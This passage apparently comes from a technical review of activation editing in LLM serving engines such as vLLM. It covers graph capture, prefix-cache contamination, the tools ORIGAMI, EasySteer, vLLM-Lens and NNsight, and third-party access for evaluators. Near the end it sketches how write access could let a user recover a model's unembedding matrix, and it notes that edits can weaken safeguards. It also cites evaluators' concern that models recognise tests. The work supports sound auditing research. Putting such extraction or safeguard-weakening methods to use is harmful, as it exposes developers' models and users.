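For the batch above, m is 0 for rows 0 to 5 and 1 for rows 6 to 9. Before the next pass, the engine writes a new mask to the same address, with a 1 only at row 2. The recorded commands stay the same. The mask can also select rows to overwrite with a stored value c, if the recorded operation is h′ = (1 − m)h + mc.

ORIGAMI, the system that Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, stores one bit for each pair of request and installed edit, and updates the bits before every pass. Each edit's kernel reads that edit's bits to find the rows it may change.

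A mask can switch a recorded operation on or off, but it can't introduce a new one. To add an operation, the engine has to record the graph again or run the new code outside it. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes a setting that turns graphs off and a "piecewise" setting that records most of the pass but runs attention and other incompatible operations eagerly. In eager execution, the CPU launches operations one by one. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes "breakable" graphs, which also allow eager breaks and don't need a compiler.

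An edit that relies on such gaps could work only intermittently. According to an answer in the forum thread *Question about full cudagraph of FlashAttention-v2*, vLLM by default uses a full graph when every request is decoding and piecewise graphs when some are in prefill. The edit could therefore work while another user's prompt is in prefill and stop working when that prefill ends. A researcher might be unable to reproduce this behaviour on an otherwise idle server.

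### Values that are never stored

Engines also save time by merging several operations into one kernel. The intermediate values exist only briefly in fast on-chip memory, where a hook can't reach them. The main example is attention scores. FlashAttention, the usual method in vLLM and SGLang, processes the keys in blocks, using each block's scores to update a running output and then discarding them. It therefore has no equivalent of the hook points that TransformerLens provides before and after softmax.

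ORIGAMI can replace FlashAttention with a variant called FlashInspect, which saves the scores above a chosen threshold. Softmax divides each exponentiated score by the total over all keys. That total isn't available until the kernel has processed every key, but the kernel can drop small scores early because the running total only grows. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the exponentiated scores arrive as 3, 1 and 8. Their shares of the running total are 3/3, 1/4 and 8/12, so the kernel permanently drops the second score. A later step divides the other two by the final total of 12 and drops the first, whose share is now 0.25.

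A token's attention weights sum to one, so at most 100 of them can exceed a threshold of 0.01. Storing only those weights for 16,000 tokens means at most 1.6 million scores per head instead of 256 million. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts of about that length, FlashInspect increased the average time between generated tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time.

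This provides only read access, since the kernel has already used the scores by the time it exports them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gets the same information by saving queries and keys and recomputing the attention weights afterwards. That method can't change the forward pass either.

A user can instead edit what goes into the attention kernel or what comes out. ORIGAMI exposes the queries, keys and values. It also exposes the heads' outputs before the output matrix, which a researcher needs in order to zero a single head. But editing a single attention link between two positions would still require a different attention kernel.

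Merged operations can also cause errors in edits to the residual stream, and an engine that handles steering correctly may still handle patching incorrectly. Suppose a layer passes on the stream in two parts, 7 and 5, which the next kernel adds. Steering by adding 3 to either part gives 15, as intended. Patching by overwriting the first part with a stored stream value of 20 gives 25 instead of 20, because the kernel still adds the 5.

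### Models split across GPUs

Large models need several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer, and the GPUs add up their partial results so that all of them have the same residual stream. Suppose two GPUs compute 3 and 4, which sum to 7, and the user wants to add 10:

| Where the edit runs | Stream on GPU 1 | Stream on GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPUs, after the sum | 17 | 17 |
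| GPU 1 only, after the sum | 17 | 7 |
| Both GPUs, before the sum | 27 | 27 |

When a layer is split across two GPUs, adding a steering vector on both after their partial outputs are summed gives the right result. Adding it on only one GPU after the sum gives the two halves of the next layer different inputs, and adding it on both before the sum counts it twice. *vLLM-lens* applies steering on every GPU but reads activations from only one, since the copies are identical.

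Heads are different because each GPU computes only some of them. If four GPUs share 32 heads, head 20 (counting from 0) is the fifth head on the third GPU, and an edit to it should run only there. The user shouldn't have to know this, so a request that names "head 20" ought to work however the operator has divided the model.

With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a different group of layers, so the server must send a steering vector to the GPU that holds the layer being steered. If an edit checks layer 7 to decide whether to steer layer 30, the result of the check may have to travel between machines along with the activations.

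A model split across devices can still be edited during generation. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a scaled vector to the attention output of a model running under tensor parallelism. The edit happens within the usual forward pass, so the key-value cache keeps working and no extra pass is needed.

### Drafted tokens

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This makes decoding two to five times faster for some methods, according to Schmitt-Ulms in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. A decode step can then process several tokens per request. If the draft model proposes four tokens, the large model may process five rows, one per token, and then reject the last two. A schedule that weakens steering with each token needs a different strength for each row. If a rejected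 token triggered a conditional edit, the server also has to undo the trigger.

Steering the large model but not the draft model makes the two disagree more often. With exact verification, the text still follows the steered model's probabilities, but the speed-up shrinks. Suppose the large model accepts each of four drafted tokens with probability p, independently, until the first rejection. Counting the token that the large model supplies itself, the average number of tokens per pass is

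(1 − p⁵) / (1 − p)

This is 3.4 for p = 0.8 and 1.9 for p = 0.5. Steering that lowered acceptance by that much would reduce speed by over 40%, even if adding the vector took no time.

There is little evidence on how large the loss is in practice. *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes combining ordinary activation steering with speculative decoding as largely unexplored. Its method steers the draft model to match the large one, using activations from several depths of the large model. If a user edits an earlier layer, those activations would already reflect the edit, so this kind of draft model might follow the steering better than one that receives only text.

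vLLM has also turned this machinery into a way of reading activations. Since version 0.18, it can send them to a dummy draft model, which stores them without drafting anything, and then save them to a file. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The file covers only the prompt. The dummy model receives copies, so changing them would have no effect on the text.

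### When a cached prompt hides or leaks an edit

Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text share the keys and values computed for that text. This can make the results wrong even if the edit works correctly.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the engine recognises a repeated prompt. It divides the text into blocks and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each. The hash covers the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extras such as the identifiers of LoRA adapters and images. If a new request produces a hash the engine has already stored, it reuses that block's keys and values. Activation edits aren't among the extras. The documentation describes caching as having no effect on the model's output, which is true only if the same tokens always give the same keys and values.

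Only full blocks qualify, and *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) gives the default size as 16 tokens. A 40-token prompt therefore has two full blocks, covering positions 0 to 31, and eight tokens left over. Two requests with this prompt can interfere in several ways:

| First request | Second request | Result of the second request |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Edit at position 10 | The edit never runs |
| No edit | Steering at all 40 tokens | Steering reaches only the last 8 |
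| Edit at position 10 | No edit | The model uses edited keys and values |
| Steering with vector A | Steering with vector B | A affects the first 32 tokens, B the last 8 |

A skipped edit at position 10 can be mistaken for evidence that the activation doesn't matter, and partial steering can be mistaken for the effect of a weak vector. The third case is the most serious on a shared server, because the second request may come from someone who doesn't know about activation editing. Many users' requests start with the same instructions from an app's developer, so matching blocks are common.

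Prefix caching interferes less with edits at the final prompt token. The engine must process that token to predict the next one, so it can't skip the edit. But it can still cache the edited keys and values if the token completes a block.

vLLM also caches blocks of generated text once they are full, so a steered answer can carry over into the next turn. *Improving Activation Steering* calls this "KV-cache contamination" and reports that the damage to coherence builds up over several turns.

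The simplest remedy is to turn prefix caching off, but the server must then recompute every shared prompt. vLLM also lets each request include a salt, a piece of text that goes into the first block's hash and so affects all later hashes. The feature is meant to stop users from learning about each other's prompts by timing the server's responses. A client could use it for edits by deriving the salt from the edit's site, positions, value, strength and operation. Only requests with the same edit would then share blocks.

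But runs with different salts can't share even the blocks before the edit, which are identical in every run. The engine could avoid recomputing those blocks by adding the edit's fingerprint only from the first affected block onwards, much as it already does with images. For 1,000 different edits at the final token of a 10,000-token prompt, the server would then process about 26,000 prompt tokens, compared with 10 million if caching is off or each edit has its own salt.

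Cache reuse also causes a problem for patching. If the engine takes a source prompt's keys and values from the cache, it doesn't compute the residual stream for those tokens, so a hook can't save it. vLLM's extraction feature avoids this by keeping the activations in the same kind of paged memory as the keys and values.

ORIGAMI doesn't support different edits for requests that share a cached prefix. The descriptions of vLLM Hook, EasySteer and vLLM-Lens mention no safeguard against reusing a prefix cached under a different edit. Until an operator confirms that one exists, a user can test for the problem by sending the same long prompt without an edit, with one, and then without it again. The first and third results should match, apart from small rounding differences. The second should match the same edited request sent with a fresh cache salt.

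### What four tools can write

Four recent tools add write access to vLLM, but they differ in how much a request can specify.

| Tool | Sites it can edit | What the user can set | How the edit runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Residual stream | Vector, layers, positions, strength | PyTorch hooks |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Outputs of chosen layers | Method, vector, layers, strength | Inside the CUDA graph by default |
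| EasySteer | Layer outputs, router logits | Vectors, layers, positions, trigger tokens, stage | Layer wrapper, partly inside the graph |
| ORIGAMI | Eight kinds of site | Which installed edits apply | Inside the CUDA graph |

vLLM-Lens comes closest to what a researcher with many small experiments needs, since each request can carry its own vector and list of positions. The built-in edit is steering, though. A user could imitate a patch by adding the difference between two activations, with the drawbacks that has when other edits are active. Any other operation means changing the plug-in's source code.

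vLLM Hook comes from IBM, whose repository page *vLLM.hook* describes the earlier version 0. Version 1, released in November 2026, has separate components for saving activations, saving queries and keys, and steering. A configuration file sets the steering, and each request can override it. The main change is that version 1 builds these operations into the CUDA graph. Ko and colleagues note that ordinary PyTorch hooks still work only in eager mode, so vLLM-Lens presumably has to do without graphs. They describe the slowdown in version 1 as small but don't give a figure.

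Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer specifically for steering. It wraps each layer when the model loads and changes the layer's output. It can also change router logits, the scores that determine which sub-networks process a token in a mixture-of-experts model. An edit can depend on the token, its position, or whether the model is in prefill or decode. Several vectors can act on one token, with a rule for resolving conflicts. Researchers can also add their own steering algorithms.

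In one test, Xu and colleagues showed that a token-triggered edit can work in a serving engine. They steered models at the boundaries between reasoning steps to shorten their reasoning. On school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 40% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. A 7-billion-parameter version generated 13% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

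ORIGAMI, released in July 2026, supports the widest range of sites and conditions, but the operator has to install each edit, including its steering vector, before the server starts. A request only selects which installed edits apply. This suits a company that wants a few tested edits available at all times, but not a patching sweep, in which every run writes a different value. ORIGAMI also doesn't strictly separate the memory of different edits or check custom kernels for safety, so an operator couldn't let strangers upload their own edits.

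### What the edits cost

Blum and colleagues measured how much steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slowed generation on two A100 GPUs, with 250 prompts arriving as fast as the server could take them. Compared with vLLM without steering, the average time between generated tokens rose by 1.2% with ORIGAMI, 154% with NNsight (a library that runs users' code inside a model) and 443% with TransformerLens.

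The loss in total throughput was larger. Across tests of reading and steering, NNsight and TransformerLens processed 85% to 99.8% fewer tokens per second than plain vLLM. Blum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of CUDA graphs. But TransformerLens doesn't run on vLLM, so its figure reflects every difference between a research library and a serving engine, not just the effect of adding one vector.

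EasySteer allows a fairer comparison because all its modes use vLLM. In the same study, simple steering with one vector ran inside the graph and added about as little overhead as with ORIGAMI. More complex edits fell back to a mode that splits the graph and runs Python in the gaps, which reduced throughput by up to 39%. With graphs off entirely, four published methods lost 56% to 82% of throughput on EasySteer and at most 6% on ORIGAMI. The graph seems to account for most of the difference.

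Xu and colleagues report much smaller throughput losses for EasySteer. They steered all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU, and throughput fell by 12.3% for outputs of up to 128 tokens and 6.5% for outputs of up to 2,048. The baseline may explain the disagreement. The sample code in their paper turns CUDA graphs off, and if their unsteered runs did the same, the comparison leaves out the slowdown from losing the graphs. This is plausible because their unsteered model generated only 68 tokens per second for a single request, which is slow for a model this small.

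They also found that on long outputs, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, both older steering libraries. Those libraries run on Hugging Face's Transformers with fixed batches, so most of EasySteer's advantage probably comes from vLLM.

Edits that need large networks also take up GPU memory that the engine would otherwise use for the key-value cache. On Llama-3.1-70B, a set of sparse autoencoders occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. The server could handle about 35 requests at once with them active, and about 50 after ORIGAMI switched them off and returned their memory to the cache. Disabling an installed edit this way takes microseconds, not counting the transfer of memory, whereas restarting vLLM without it took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model.

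vLLM-Lens's developers tested its speed at reading activations, not editing them. They generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B and saved one layer's activations for every token. They report that vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, but about 20% slower than vLLM with nothing saved. Reading requires moving large amounts of data off the GPU and steering doesn't, so these ratios are not a guide to the speed of edits. They may also soon be out of date. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though it was still 1.9 times slower on four.

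## How a user states an edit, and how few operations would be enough

Existing tools let a user describe an edit by writing a function that runs at a hook, recording a series of operations for a server to carry out, or choosing from a fixed list. A function allows almost any experiment, but whoever runs the model has to trust the user's code. A fixed list requires much less trust but limits the user to what is on it.

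Two edits, a patch and a steering edit, are enough to compare them. The patch copies the residual stream from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", after layer 12 and at the last token of the landmark. Suppose that token is at position 4 in both prompts. The steering edit adds 4v, where v is the steering vector, after layer 12 at every token of a prompt and its answer. Layer and position numbers start at 0.

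### A function at a hook

In TransformerLens, each edit is a short function attached to a hook:

```python
site = "blocks.12.hook_out"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(source)

def patch(h, hook):
    h[:, 4] = cache[site][:, 4]
    return h

def steer(h, hook):
    return h + 4 * v

model.run_with_hooks(destination, fwd_hooks=[(site, patch)])

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(site, steer)]):
    model.generate(prompt)
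```

In this code, the steering function runs in every forward pass while it is attached, so it covers the whole answer without the user specifying a generation step. To steer only the third new token, the function would have to count passes itself.

Because the function is ordinary Python, it can also run a trained network or read a file during the forward pass. This works well for researchers with their own copy of a model, but on a shared server it could let a user copy the weights or read other people's prompts.

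Activations saved in one tool don't always carry over to another. Until recently, TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside the library and by default adjusted the weights on loading, for example by centring those that write to the residual stream. An activation saved under that default may differ from the one a serving engine computes for the same model and prompt, so patching it in could change more than the researcher intended. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that wraps the original Hugging Face model and leaves its weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old adjustments.

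### A recorded graph

NNsight lets users write an experiment on their own computer and run it on someone else's. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built it together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded for researchers to share. In NNsight, the two edits look like this:

```python
layer = lm.model.layers[12]

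with lm.trace([source, destination], remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, 4] = layer.output[0][0, 4]
    logits = lm.output.save()

with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    layer.output[0][:] = layer.output[0] + 4 * v
    logits = lm.output.save()
```

The patch runs both prompts side by side and copies from prompt 0 to prompt 1, so nothing has to be stored between requests. The steering code edits activations during one pass over the prompt. During generation, the model runs the layer many times, and the same edit can run each time.

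The code inside each `with` block doesn't run line by line in the usual way:

1. `layer.output` is a placeholder for a value that doesn't exist yet. Each operation on a placeholder adds a node to a graph and returns another placeholder.
2. When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. It can first check the shapes of all the arrays without running the model.
3. NDIF attaches hooks at the sites in the graph. When the forward pass reaches one, the hook runs the part of the graph that depends on that site and writes any changed value back into the model.
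4. NDIF deletes each value once no later node needs it, and returns only those marked with `save()`.

NDIF therefore receives a short list of operations, such as "read this layer's output" and "write to this slice", instead of a program. It accepts only operations on a whitelist and gives users no direct access to the weights, so many people can share one copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that runs researchers' arbitrary code and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each user. In the design they describe, however, NDIF handles requests for a model one at a time, and in a test with up to 100 users, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

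A graph can't write a value from a late layer into an earlier one during the same pass. NNsight solves this with a session, which sends several passes in one request and lets later passes use values from earlier ones without the user downloading them.

The paper's patching example shows that none of this protects a user from choosing the wrong token. It reads the activation at index 5 of "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and writes it at index 6 of "The Louvre is located in the city of". The version written with PyTorch hooks pads on the left, and both prompts end in the same six words, so the last token of each landmark should have the same index. At least one index seems to be wrong, although the paper reports that the answer still changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

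### What it costs to move activations to the user

Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' computers. It can return the residual stream after a chosen layer, but users must edit it on their own machine and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on the same server, with one GPU and a network speed of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching, partly because it also calculated the logit difference on the server and returned only that.

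The test used batches of 32 sentences. If each sentence has 15 tokens and the model is 4,096 numbers wide, one layer's residual stream for a batch takes up 3.9 MB, which takes about 0.07 seconds to send each way at that network speed. That delay is tolerable for a single edit, but editing all 32 layers in turn would add over four seconds to a forward pass that might otherwise take a fraction of a second.

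NDIF also saves the time needed to load a model, but each request takes longer than it would on the researcher's own hardware. These are the times in seconds for two models:

| | Loading, own hardware | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own hardware | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

For the larger model, the extra 0.85 seconds per request outweighs the faster loading after about 27 requests. A sweep of 480 patched runs is therefore quicker on local hardware, unless the user can combine many runs in one request. Most researchers don't have the hardware to run a model that size. For local work, the choice of library hardly affects speed. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with NNsight, TransformerLens and two other libraries.

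### A fixed list with parameters

With a fixed list, the user sends a description and the server supplies all the code. The two edits could look like this:

```json
{"site": "residual.12", "position": 4, "steps": "prefill",
 "operation": "overwrite",
 "value": {"prompt": "The Eiffel Tower is in",
           "site": "residual.12", "position": 4}}

{"site": "residual.12", "position": "all", "steps": "all",
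 "operation": "add", "value": "v", "strength": 4}
```

Here the user has to state the generation steps, and the server can reject a faulty request before running it. ORIGAMI's language for installing edits already works much like this. Blum and colleagues express conditional refusal steering in a few lines that name the operation, the layers and the condition. A library of 15 ready-made GPU programs does the arithmetic. ORIGAMI rejects an edit that omits an argument, names a site the model doesn't have, or tests its condition too late to affect the write.

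The library pyvene also takes a description of the edit, though for experiments on the user's own computer. The user configures which parts of the model to read or overwrite, and pyvene attaches the hooks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that pyvene can also run on top of NNsight. A service could likewise offer users a short list of operations and translate each request into a graph or a set of hooks.

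### Testing five operations against 20 methods

A plausible short list has five operations: overwrite, add, project out (remove a direction), clamp, and write if a condition holds. Each also needs a site, a position and a range of steps. Leaving aside the condition, all of them are cases of one formula:

h′ = Ah + b

| Operation | A | b |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with s | 0 | s |
| Add αv | I | αv |
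| Project out d, leaving an average score m | I − ddᵀ | md |
| Clamp an active feature to α | I − deᵀ | (α − β)d |

I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. In the last row, d is the feature's direction and e·h + β is its current value, where e is the feature's encoder vector and β is its bias. If the feature is inactive, its value is 0 and clamping adds αd. Projecting out a direction is the same as clamping with e = d and β = 0, so the list could be even shorter.

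A server could offer only the general formula, but named operations let users avoid sending a full matrix, which takes up 33.6 MB for a model 4,096 numbers wide, compared with 8.2 kB for a vector.

Blum and colleagues' survey of 20 methods provides a rough test of the list. Seven methods only read activations, eight always write and five write conditionally. The survey sorts the methods into ten groups and gives the site for one representative of each. It doesn't record the arithmetic, so the table's last column is inferred from how the methods work.

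| Method | When it writes | Site | Likely operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Direction | Always | After MLP, all layers | Project out |
| Activation Addition | Always | After MLP, all layers | Add |
| Sentiment steering | Always | After MLP, all layers | Add |
| Cross-lingual intervention | Always | After MLP, all layers | Not listed: multiply by a learned matrix |
| SEAL | At certain tokens | After MLP, all layers | Add |
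| Conditional refusal | If an activation passes a test | After MLP, several layers | Add |
| Semantics-adaptive steering | Depends on activations | After MLP, several layers | Not listed: scale chosen elements |
| SAKE | Always | After MLP, one layer | Not listed: apply a learned map |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Always | After MLP, one layer | Add |
| Steering without side effects | Always | After MLP or attention, several layers | Add |
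| Truthful intervention | Always | Inside attention, all layers | Add |
| SteerMoE | Depends on the router | Router scores, all layers | Overwrite |
| Two Experts | Depends on the router | Router scores, all layers | Not listed: scale |
| Hallucination probe, toxicity detection, sparse autoencoder features | Never | After MLP, one layer | Read only |
| Universal prefixes, attention graphs, Lookback Lens, LLM-Check | Never | Attention scores, several layers | Read only |

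The five listed operations cover nine of the 13 methods that edit activations. The other four seem to multiply the activation, so a sixth operation, multiplying by an uploaded matrix, would probably cover them too. Scaling chosen elements needs only a vector with one factor per element.

But the survey is a poor test of overwriting, because it covers methods that a company might run in a live service, and none of the 13 takes its value from a run on another prompt. Patching and ablation depend on such values. They need only the overwrite operation, but the value may be zero, a mean, an uploaded vector, or an activation from a different prompt, layer and position. For research, a service with a single overwrite operation and a good choice of values would be more useful than one with ten operations and no way to refer to a stored activation.

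Some steering edits don't fit the formula because they depend on the length of the activation h. Two options on the add operation would cover the common cases. One scales the strength to that length, and the other restores the original length after the edit.

### Where a short list fails

Learned edits are the clearest case where simple operations are not enough, because no list of them can replace the trained network that FLAS runs in the middle of the forward pass.

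Path patching needs no operation beyond overwriting, so a short list of operations can support it if users can also name a value from an edited run, read a site before overwriting it, and put many edits in one request. NNsight's sessions already let users refer to a value from one pass in another.

Attention patterns are difficult to edit because fast attention programs never store the attention weights, which leaves no site at which to apply the edit. To support these edits, the server would have to switch to a slower attention program for that request, and it could report the expected slowdown to the user in advance.

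Other experiments, such as patching between two prompts at every generation step, need several runs to interact during generation. Methods that use gradients, including learning an optimal constant for ablation, need a backward pass. NNsight can provide gradients, but an interface with a fixed list of edits would not gain them by adding another kind of edit.

An interface could reasonably start by allowing edits only to the residual stream, which exists in almost every current language model and supplies each layer's input. Of the 13 writing methods in the survey, 10 write to the output of an MLP or attention layer, and adding a vector there is the same as adding it to the stream. A user can even reproduce a fixed addition to one head's output by multiplying the added vector by the head's part of the output matrix and adding the result to the stream between attention and the MLP. But the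 stream mixes everything earlier layers have written, so overwriting it can show that a layer and position matter, but not which head or neuron is responsible, which is the question in most of the circuit research in earlier sections. A residual-only interface would be enough for most steering and for the first stage of a patching study, but a researcher who wanted to explain the result would soon need access to the heads' outputs and the MLP neurons.

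### What access proposals say about changing activations

For closed models, the developer decides which operations outsiders may use. Proposals for giving researchers and auditors deeper access cover reading activations in much more detail than changing them.

In the oldest and most specific proposal, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) treat inspecting and modifying a model as separate kinds of access. Modifying includes changes to weights, activations, attention and the residual stream, as well as custom functions that calculate a change during the forward pass. They point out that a researcher can learn something from ablating a component without seeing its original value, so write access doesn't have to include read access.

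Of the 25 interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's review of safety research, none relied only on a model behind an API. The researchers had internal access, used open models or combined several kinds of access. Yet Bucknall and Trager don't include activation editing among the core features they recommend for a research API, which are model information, logits and sampling controls, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models.

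In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class observing activations as "grey-box" access. They class changing activations as "white-box" access, together with gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function. They match grey-box access to "the state of the art" in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and white-box access to the code's "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a developer could meet the state of the art without allowing any edits to activations. The white-box level seems too broad, because adding a vector at one layer reveals far less about a model than returning its gradients.

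Auditing proposals are vaguer about edits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists activations, attention patterns, gradients and embeddings among the internals an auditor might need, but doesn't mention changing them. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't mean the paper opposes edits. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard instrumentation interface between the evaluator and the model. Its abstract offers evaluators "analytical signals" without raw parameters, but doesn't mention edits. The proposal relies on protected hardware that it describes as ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

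Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells protected cloud computing, describes a proposal by the organisation Pour Demain that would let evaluators steer representations as well as record activations, analyse expert routing and obtain input gradients. Pour Demain used Tinfoil's containers to show that vLLM-Lens can run in a protected environment. vLLM-Lens already supports additions to the residual stream, so outside evaluators could get at least one of the five operations without much new software.

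### What researchers can use now

Researchers can already edit open-weight models through NDIF or on their own servers. NDIF doesn't provide access to closed models such as Claude, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a developer could adopt the same design while keeping its weights secret.

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of closed models can often only send prompts and read outputs. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, asked for deeper access in May 2026, partly on the grounds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It wants evaluators to be able to use steering in alignment tests, as in the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Such access was therefore probably not yet routine.

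The nearest thing to a secure service for closed models is a recent benchmarking pilot, in which Google DeepMind (2026) let outside organisations test a small Gemini model on confidential questions inside a protected environment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that each party submitted its code and data for approval before anything ran on the protected GPUs. The pilot tested the model's answers, not edits to its activations. But *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lists a next step that is close to what NNsight does: software that records an experiment and runs it later without revealing the model's architecture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

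### The risks for a developer

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft, manipulation, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. For activation editing, the most obvious danger is user code running next to the weights. NDIF addresses this with its whitelist, while the Gemini pilot relied on approval of each party's code. Approval is slow, and according to *Double Blind Evals*, legal agreements and code review now hinder this kind of evaluation more than computing costs do. A fixed list of operations would help because the developer could review the code for each operation once instead of reviewing every experiment.

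A user might also work out some of the model's weights from its responses, even if the server runs no user code. Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities alone can reveal a model's width. Write access makes the problem worse because the logits are the unembedding matrix times the normalised residual stream. A user who could overwrite the final stream with any vector and see every logit could recover the matrix one column at a time, apart from scale factors. For a model of width 4,096, that would take about 4,096 runs.

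To address such risks, Charnock and colleagues mainly propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers and providing access through an API, or having evaluators work on site. An API that accepts edits can go further by keeping activations on the server too. The user would name two prompts, a site and a position, and the server would do the patching and return only the logit difference. A sweep of 480 runs would then return 480 numbers, or about 2 kB, instead of the 3.9 MB of activations it uses. The server could also build means and steering vectors from the user's prompts. Users could not train their own probes or upload arbitrary vectors, so a developer might offer uploads only to evaluators it trusts more, with limits on the number of runs and the precision of the results.

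Even the name of a site can reveal something about a model, since "layer 79" implies that it has at least 80 layers. A developer who wanted to hide this could let users choose a site by relative depth, such as 40% of the way through the model, but this would make results harder to compare between models. Edits can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers would need to limit write access to vetted users, log their requests and keep edited models separate from public services.
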